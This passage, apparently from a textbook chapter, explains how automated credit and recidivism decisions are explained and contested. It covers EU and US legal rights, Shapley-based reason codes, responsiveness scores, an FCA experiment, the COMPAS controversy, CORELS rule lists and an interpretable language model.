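In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court described what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

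European law thus comes closer than Regulation B to requiring lenders to explain what would change the decision. A lender could tell the applicant in the worked example that low utilization, with the rest of the file unchanged, would have led to approval. But the Court gave this as one acceptable form of explanation and did not specify which changes a company has to disclose. The lender could instead tell the applicant that clearing both the delinquency and the inquiries would have led to approval, without mentioning utilization.

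A more specific right applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive lets the consumer ask for human intervention. This includes the right to receive a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic and risks, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

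Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring of individuals. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, but not Article 86 itself, which makes it less clear when the right will take practical effect.

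### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons, but the official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. In the loan model, short history and high utilization have no separate points, so the lender first needs a way to divide their joint effect between them.

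Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant as reasons. Several measures of credit history, for example, may form one factor.
2. Choose an approved reference profile.
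3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. State the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

The first two steps can decide the outcome before anything is calculated. The table shows the procedure applied to the loan applicant, with room for two reasons. It also includes averages over groups of references, as in the regulator's two examples. "All applicants" refers to the invented population used earlier.

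| Reference | D | Q | H | U | Reasons stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean file | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | delinquency, inquiries |
| clean file, with H and U grouped | 3 | 2.5 | 4 together | | history and utilization, delinquency |
| all applicants | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | short history, delinquency |
| approved applicants closest to the threshold | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | short history, high utilization |

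The last row gives the delinquency no weight because it compares the refused applicant with the approved applicants closest to the threshold, who score −0.5. In this model, everyone with that score has both a delinquency and many inquiries, as does the refused applicant. The refused applicant differs from them only in having both a short history and high utilization.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first of the regulator's two methods makes this comparison, which also serves the notice's educational purpose by showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, and they discuss using the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal. But their own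 illustration uses someone at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature, who may far exceed the lender's requirements.

The argument works well in the loan example, because correcting either reason in the last row would get the applicant the loan, while correcting either reason in the first row would not. However, the applicant no longer learns about the delinquency. If the credit bureau recorded it by mistake, correcting it wouldn't reverse this refusal, but it might help with the next lender. The official interpretation allows both the near-threshold average and the average over all applicants, so a lender could lawfully state either "high utilization" or "delinquency" alongside the short history.

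The procedure's treatment of joint effects is harder to defend or replace. A lender could rank each factor by how much the score would fall if only that factor changed, which would put history and utilization first at 4 points each. But this rule would fail if the model added 4 points when *either* history was short *or* utilization was high. For an applicant with both problems, fixing one would leave the full penalty in place, so the rule would give both factors zero. Shapley values would give them 2 points each. Shanklin and colleagues therefore use the individual effects to criticize the procedure but don't propose them as a substitute.

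Other companies offer tools for choosing which reasons to disclose. In a 2023 study, FinRegLab and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested several of these tools, using different criteria to assess the disclosed reasons. No tool did best on every task, which is unsurprising if different purposes call for different reasons.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

To measure how often the stated reasons would fail as advice, Cheon and colleagues gave each feature a *responsiveness score*:

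μⱼ(x) = share of the changes open to person x on feature j that lead to approval

The method starts with rules about which changes are possible. For example, applicants can't change their age at will, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and adding years of account history also adds years of age. A program then lists every case the applicant could reach by changing one feature, including any changes this causes in other features, and runs the model on each. If there are too many cases to list, it takes a random sample. Because the program needs only the model's outputs, the method works for any type of model.

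In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is denied credit. The model would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. A feature with a score above zero is *responsive*, because changing it alone can obtain the loan. If every feature scores zero, the person either has to change several at once or has a *fixed prediction*, which no change open to them would reverse.

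An ordinary model can make a fixed prediction, meaning one the applicant cannot change. Cheon and colleagues construct a model that uses only savings and whether the applicant is at least 60. In their data, most younger people with high savings repaid, while most people in every other group did not. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with high savings, so a 65-year-old is denied no matter how much they save.

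Cheon and colleagues tested the reasons that standard methods would produce on three public data sets: home equity credit applications from FICO, the German credit data, and the largest, from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They trained several models on each data set and listed the four top-scoring features for each applicant a model refused. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, as percentages of refused applicants.

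| Data set | No recourse | One change can be enough | Several changes needed | SHAP list has a responsive feature | LIME list has a responsive feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, 5,842 people | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| German, 1,000 people | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 53.2 | 34.5 |

On the FICO data, 77.3 percent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 percent of LIME explanations contained no responsive feature. The explanation methods account for only part of this failure, because for 59 percent of the refused applicants no single change would have been enough, so no list could have included a responsive feature. Among the other 41 percent, SHAP explanations included at least one for just over half and LIME explanations for fewer than one in five. On the German data, SHAP explanations never included a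 responsive feature, although nearly three-quarters of refused applicants could have been approved by changing a single feature.

Dropping features that people can't change, such as age, before making the list raised SHAP's share of useful lists on the FICO data only from 22.7 to 29.7 percent. For many features that people can change in principle, changing them still won't get a particular person the loan, as with the delinquency in the worked example.

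The lender's choice of model also greatly affected how many refused applicants had recourse. On the FICO data, 56.1 percent of applicants were refused with logistic regression and 57.0 percent with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Of those refused, 22.2 percent had no recourse with logistic regression, compared with 53.1 percent with XGBoost. A lender that compared only accuracy and approval rates wouldn't notice this difference.

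These estimates are favourable because Cheon and colleagues imposed only constraints nobody could dispute, so they counted a change as possible even if a real person would struggle to make it. The responsiveness score doesn't measure effort either. In the loan model, short history and high utilization both score 1, although an applicant can pay down a card much sooner than they can build a long history. The score also depends on the range of values the analyst allows. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion dollars as a loose upper limit on income. If a lender approves anyone above some ordinary income, almost every value in that range would qualify, so income would score close to 1 however large a raise the applicant needed.

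Even a responsive feature can mislead if the notice doesn't give the size or direction of the change. Cheon and colleagues looked for such cases in an XGBoost model trained on the original, continuous values from Give Me Some Credit. One refused person was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66 percent, refuse them at 55 percent, and approve them again at anything below about 50 percent. Another earned $4,100 a month and could get the loan by changing that income, but only by earning at least $581 less. A notice that listed "income" would probably lead this person to seek a raise. Fewer than 7 percent of SHAP and LIME explanations included even one responsive feature that led to approval at every value past some threshold and had to change in the direction people would expect.

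Cheon and colleagues suggest giving lists of reasons only to people who have a responsive feature. For fixed predictions, they would withhold the explanation and notify the developers or a regulator. Alerting a regulator is a good idea, but a US lender can't withhold the principal reasons for a denial. The applicant may also need those reasons for something other than recourse. If a model refuses everyone over 60, a 65-year-old applicant has a strong interest in knowing that age was the reason. The notice could state the reason and add that changing other entries wouldn't have led to approval.

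### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

A notice may also help an applicant realise that the lender has made a mistake. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, and two academics tested this in an experiment with 8,860 adults (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). They asked participants to imagine they had applied for a credit card and to accept or challenge five decisions, and paid them for each correct answer. The FCA has no rule that specifically requires lenders to explain AI systems, though its Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need for properly informed decisions.

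Two of the five decisions were correct. In the third, the algorithm had used a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the fourth, it had refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of the number of debt collection accounts. In the fifth, it had ignored relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but didn't show which items the algorithm had used. The second gave only the features it had used and their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table's first column of figures gives the share of correct judgments, except in the last row, where it gives the share of confident participants. The other columns give the difference from the first in percentage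 points.

| | All available data | Features used | Features with data details | The same, plus exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant information ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

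Showing participants how the algorithm worked made them more confident and slightly better at finding a wrong entry, but worse at recognising a bad rule. Those who saw the exact rule, an explanation that was faithful by construction, were the least likely to object when the rule itself was the problem. They don't seem to have been more reluctant to object in general, because all four groups judged the correct refusal about equally well.

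Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A shorter list may make a wrong entry easier to find. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the notice with all the data for the correctly refused applicant has six entries, while the notice with only the features used has one. A stated rule may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was sensible. The experiment wasn't designed to test either possibility.

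The results for the two kinds of bad rule need some caution because Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if their own simplified model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A real lender might have good reason to refuse a high earner with a debt collection account. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it compares kinds of explanation but doesn't show whether explanations help at all. Still, everyone judged the same applications, and the drop of 18 points is large. A lender that chose its notices by asking customers whether they felt well informed would have picked one of the versions that made people worse at the task.

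### Grounds for contesting a refusal

Recourse is for applicants who accept the decision and want a different one next time. An applicant who *contests* a refusal argues that the lender should reverse it now, without any change in their circumstances. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a refusal if it takes its own standards seriously.

By those standards, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid, or if the true probability of repayment, given everything in the file, met the lender's threshold but the model's estimate did not. Nobody can observe either fact when the lender decides, so the applicant needs indirect evidence.

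Many researchers expected explanations to give applicants grounds for contesting a denial. If an explanation conflicts with common sense, the applicant can point to the conflict. The person who earns $4,100 a month and could get a loan only by earning $581 less has an unusually clear case. If a higher income never makes repayment less likely, other things being equal, then at least one of the model's decisions is wrong, either the refusal at $4,100 or the approval at the lower income. The applicant has shown that the model would make an error near their own case, but the error may be the approval, so the refusal could still be correct.

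Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three kinds of explanation:

- *Counterfactuals* can conflict with the expectation that a lender treats very similar people alike. If that expectation is right, at least one decision close to the applicant's case is wrong.
- *LIME* can conflict with the expectation that a feature should count in a particular direction. If the surrogate fits well enough and its samples satisfy certain conditions, some probability estimate nearby is wrong, though perhaps no decision is.
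- *Anchors*, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision, can conflict with an applicant's belief that some fact is sufficient for approval. If the belief is right and the two sets of conditions overlap enough, some decision nearby is wrong.

These results also assume that common sense is right. Lenders have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so an error on a similar application gives the lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

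They propose three other kinds of evidence that could be sufficient. One is disagreement among equally good models, which they call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models using different random seeds, and three of them would approve the applicant. If approval is correct, seven models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, three are. A model drawn at random from this training process therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

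This is useful, but the claim that it can justify a reversal seems too strong. The guaranteed error rate is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50 percent. An even split shows the decision was close to arbitrary, but it doesn't show that approval is correct. A split of three for approval and seven against, if anything, favours the refusal. Disagreement among models is a better reason to have a human review the case again.

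An applicant has a much stronger argument if the lender's data are wrong. If the applicant in the worked example can prove that their utilization is low, the same model approves the loan, and the lender can't dismiss this without questioning the model it relies on. But correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If the delinquency is the false entry, the refusal stands even after the lender corrects it. An applicant therefore needs to see the values the lender used and run the model on corrected ones.

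The remaining kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. Similarly, a loan applicant with a short credit history might show that they have paid rent on time for ten years. A decision-maker who uses additional evidence correctly will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who ignores it. But the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue about how much it should count.

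Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all these things, though they offer this as an interpretation rather than settled law. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation could cover disagreement between models and the chance to test altered files. Meeting these claims would cost lenders money and might expose how their models work. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if a lender can't support people who want to contest automated decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

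### When a counterfactual can support a challenge

Huang and Grote are somewhat more favourable to counterfactuals, partly because they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. A counterfactual can meet that standard when it changes a feature the decision-maker had no right to use. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The second counterfactual gives him grounds to demand a review, even if the extra year is the smaller change or experience was the main reason for the rejection. A system built to give practical advice would never mention it, because Kenji cannot act on it.

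Checking for discrimination by changing an applicant's protected characteristics requires testing them in combination as well as one at a time. A model might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were changed, but accept them if both were. With two protected characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31. The test also works only if the model uses the characteristic as an input. Many lending models don't use race, so changing it can't reveal discrimination through a substitute such as postcode.

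Counterfactuals can also show that a pattern doesn't apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a medical model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The vegan learns that the model wouldn't have flagged a meat-eater. The connection is reasonable for most people, because low iron can cause fatigue, but this person has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual identifies the assumption to challenge, although recognising it as wrong takes medical knowledge. The diagnosis is overruling evidence that gives a reason to change the prediction, so the two papers disagree less than it might seem.

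Huang and Grote are nearly as pessimistic as Freiesleben and colleagues about using counterfactuals to find errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the error if the bank told her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knew that hers was already lower. But a true counterfactual about some other feature would not reveal the error. It would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

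Their proposal would allow an applicant a limited number of test changes, chosen with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit matters because enough queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The applicant in the worked example could discover, with a copy of the file and a single query, that a wrong utilization figure had caused the denial.

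## Recidivism scores and models that need no separate explanation

Defendants can't check how correcting their file would change their COMPAS score, because its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. Journalists and researchers have tried to explain COMPAS by building imitations of it. Their dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants is partly about what these imitations can prove.

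### What goes into a COMPAS score

COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Wisconsin judges see a report with three bars that show the risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that the scores compare a defendant with a group of people with similar records and don't give that defendant's own chance of reoffending.

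Even the number of inputs is hard to establish. The questionnaire has 137 items. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of risk inputs at six and explains that most of the other items assess a person's needs. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137. The counts differ partly because COMPAS first combines groups of answers into subscales. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as

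−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide leaves out the weights and doesn't explain how the answers form the subscales.

### How a court treated the secrecy

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS gave him high scores on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited these scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

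Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check whether his score was accurate without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The report had listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, so he could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. The judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

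The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports containing a score must include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

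The ruling protects a defendant's ability to check the inputs to a risk score, but not to get an explanation of it. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out how much they had raised his score or whether a different answer would have moved him out of the high-risk range. The warnings don't help the judge with this either. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Northpointe replies that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic, but giving an agency access doesn't give it to the defendant.

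### ProPublica's analysis of the scores

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports two different kinds of evidence. The first is a comparison of error rates, which can be made without knowing how COMPAS works. In the table, a medium or high score (5 or more) counts as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

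| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Of those not rearrested, share scored medium or high | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Of those rearrested, share scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Northpointe answered that Black and white defendants in the same risk category had the same rearrest rate, which is a different standard of fairness, as Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* explains. The two standards conflict when the groups have different rearrest rates. Let b be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of people with medium or high scores who are rearrested, and d the share of rearrested people who had such scores. The share of people wrongly scored medium or high is then

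b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × d

For all defendants, v is 61 percent and d is 63 percent. If both groups had these values, COMPAS would still give medium or high scores to about 43 percent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 26 percent of the white defendants who were not rearrested. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in rearrest rates.

ProPublica also used a surrogate model as evidence. It fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants, using race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later rearrested. It concluded that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. The published coefficients give that figure for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later rearrest. His probability of a medium or high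 score is 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. With five prior offences, the probabilities are 45 and 57 percent, a relative difference of about 26 percent.

Like the income surrogate in the postcode example, this regression relies on a feature that the model didn't use. Later rearrest has a coefficient of 0.686, larger than the 0.477 for being Black, but COMPAS can't have used it because the rearrests happened after the scoring. ProPublica included it to compare people who turned out to behave alike. The regression can describe a difference in scores between such people, but its coefficients don't show what COMPAS uses.

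### An attempt to subtract the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that the race coefficient could come from a mistake about age. They tried to recover part of the formula from the same Florida data:

1. Plot everyone's raw score, the number that COMPAS later converts to the 1-to-10 scale, against age.
2. Find the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no earlier record, whose score depends on little besides age.
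3. Fit a line to those scores, with bends where needed, and subtract it from everyone's score.
4. Test whether race helps to predict what is left.

According to Northpointe's guide, the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. In the reconstruction, an extra year lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 at age 20 and by 0.025 at age 50. Northpointe responded that the guide's formula was a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which suggests the curve may be real.

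This matters for the race coefficient because ProPublica sorted ages into three groups. In the reconstruction, age contributes −1.75 to the general score of a 28-year-old and −2.18 to that of a 38-year-old. ProPublica's regression puts both in the group from 25 to 45, so its age terms can't capture the difference of 0.43. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the race coefficient could reflect some of this difference even if COMPAS didn't use race. The 2018 paper incorrectly described ProPublica's regression as linear in age. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), says only that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age", and the objection also applies to age groups.

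Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the general score and predicted the remainder with four methods. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, for example from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That conclusion is weaker than the objection to ProPublica. The reconstruction is itself an imitation and relies on assumptions that only Northpointe can check. It also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and left much of the score unexplained. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS could rely heavily on questions related to income, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage.

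Other imitations have the same problem. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes one that explains 72 percent of the variation in the violence score with seven factors, including race and the current charges. But Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS doesn't use the current charges. They also cite Fisher and colleagues, who considered all models that closely approximate COMPAS and found that some depended on race much more than others.

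The difference in error rates is well established for this county, but without the formula, its cause is not. According to Rudin and colleagues, a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates can't prove that a model uses race. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias, but that doesn't mean there is none. Nobody outside the company can rule out that the questions about work or education act as substitutes for race.

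### Mistakes that nobody can trace

Secrecy also makes clerical errors harder to correct. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the error only after the denial, and Rudin and colleagues report that he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. If the formula had been public, he could have checked by recalculating the score with the correct information.

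Such errors may be common. If staff enter one answer in a hundred incorrectly, about 73 percent of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes won't affect a given score, but 23 percent of people would still have at least one wrong answer among the 26 items that may enter the violence score.

Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores. One man whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery scored 1, the lowest possible score. Unknown answers could explain a surprisingly high score but are less likely to explain a surprisingly low one, because only the age terms reduce the score in the published formula. Some of the errors may be in the researchers' data. In the 400 cases ProPublica checked, 3.75 percent of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong.

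A simple public score can also be wrong. In California, someone typed a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a much simpler scoring system, and the defendant was released and killed a bystander before trial. Publishing the formula lets anyone with the correct file detect such an error, but doesn't prevent it.

### A rule list that a defendant can read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use *interpretable* models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the calculation without a separate explanation. COMPAS might qualify if the company published its formula, which the documentation suggests is fairly simple.

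One alternative is a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used their algorithm CORELS to produce this list from the Florida data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
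3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The table shows the prediction for an invented defendant, a 22-year-old man with three prior offences, and what it would be if one fact about him were different.

| Defendant | Rule that decides | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man, 22, three priors | ages 21–23 with two or three priors | rearrest |
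| woman, 22, three priors | ages 21–23 with two or three priors | rearrest |
| man, 22, one prior | none of the rules for rearrest | no rearrest |
| man, 22, four priors | more than three priors | rearrest |
| man, 24, three priors | none of the rules for rearrest | no rearrest |

His age and prior offences mattered together, and his sex did not. The explanation doesn't need to divide their joint effect into shares, as Shapley values did for the loan model. The prediction would have flipped if he had one prior offence instead of three, or if he were 24. He can't change either before his hearing, so for now this is a fixed prediction, but it will change when he turns 24 if he has no new offences. The explanation is faithful because the rules are the model. He would still need to check that the court had his correct age and record.

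Reading the rules also shows that the list predicts no rearrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts rearrest if she is 21. It's hard to think of a good reason why turning 21 should make her a greater risk. Her lawyer could raise this in court without any explanation software. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using a very similar CORELS list for actual decisions, but they point out that people can criticise it because they can see what it does.

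CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. The number of possible lists is enormous, so CORELS discards groups of them at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 percent of people, for a total of 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5 percent, its total can't be below 0.355 whatever rules follow, so CORELS can skip every list that begins with those two. It continues until it has checked or ruled out every list. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on the Florida data.

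Some judges may prefer a probability to a yes-or-no prediction. Rudin also presents a points system for predicting rearrest within three years of release. The invented defendant would get one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being between 18 and 24, assuming his three offences all led to arrests and none was a local ordinance violation. His two points would give him a risk of 73.1 percent. At 25 he would have one point and a risk of 50 percent. A judge who knows that he has completed a drug treatment programme can at least see what the score already includes before deciding how much to adjust it.

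### How much accuracy the simple models lose

On the Florida data, simple models appear to lose no accuracy. Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a linear model with two features, age and number of prior convictions, performed almost as well as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people recruited online to predict rearrest from short descriptions of defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) give the accuracy figures in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. The samples behind the table differ slightly, so small differences between the studies mean little.

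| Method of prediction | Accuracy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| predict that nobody is rearrested | 54.9% | calculated from ProPublica's counts |
| people recruited online | 62% | Lin and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 65% | Lin and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | Angelino and colleagues |
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |

Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other algorithms, including random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. When they allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it produced a two-rule list with accuracy similar to COMPAS's.

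equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested their two-feature model on the data used to build it, which can make a model look too accurate. This objection doesn't apply to the CORELS results, which come from people held out of the training data. equivant also argued that the comparison confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. But if a few public rules predict equally well, courts gain no accuracy from the secret formula.

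When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions, people again matched the algorithms, but the algorithms did better than people on three other data sets. The earlier results therefore don't mean that judges should do without models.

Simple models may do well here because many different models fit the data about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment that generated 350 nearly optimal models from the Florida records. The two CORELS lists are about equally accurate but disagree about some defendants, so a court that can read both still needs another reason to choose one. Those defendants might cite the disagreement as grounds for contesting a decision. The two-rule list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two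 or three. It therefore predicts rearrest for a 24-year-old man with three prior offences, while the longer list does not. For a 19-year-old man with no record, only the longer list predicts rearrest.

### What a readable model doesn't settle

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. The evidence against the trade-off is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and that understanding the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. The recidivism results are narrower evidence because no method predicts rearrest very well from the available data, so complex methods have little room to outperform simple ones.

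Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text than for tables, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Even for tables, finding a good simple model can take more computation and expertise than training a complex one, and a company may struggle to charge for three rules that a judge could memorise.

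Rudin therefore proposes that governments ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a ban makes sense in a particular field.

Readable rules can also rest on features that stand in for race. The CORELS list doesn't use race, but Angelino and colleagues found that it wrongly predicts rearrest much more often for Black than for white defendants, as COMPAS does. In the Florida data, Black defendants were younger than white defendants and had more previous crimes on record, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, both the prior record and the rearrest that the model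 predicts will partly reflect policing. The rules show that prior offences count, but not how those offences came to be recorded.

People may also fail to object to a bad rule even when they can see it, as in the FCA's experiment on credit decisions. Lawyers and researchers can criticise a published rule list, but a defendant without their help might only confirm that the court applied the rules correctly.

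Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious. But even with a good prediction, the judge would still have to decide how much a risk of rearrest should count against someone's liberty, and what else the court owes the defendant and the public.

### Language models with named concepts

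In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues reported an attempt to build interpretability into a language model. Their Steerling-8B, whose training on masked words makes removal tests more meaningful, also has a layer of named concepts just before the step that chooses the next word. This layer represents the network's internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The score for a possible next word y can then be written as

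score(y) = Σ cₖ(eₖ · W_y) + r · W_y

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is the direction that represents it inside the network, W_y is the set of weights for the word y, and r is the remainder. If two concepts contribute 2 and 0.5 and the remainder contributes 1.5, the word's score is exactly 4. The concepts and remainder have no joint effects to divide at this step, so the attribution needs no reference or averaging over orders. Developers can also weaken or remove a concept without retraining the model and see how the output changes.

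The concepts come from a system called Atlas. It generated hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for training. Steerling-8B can also identify the input words and training data relevant to any passage it writes.

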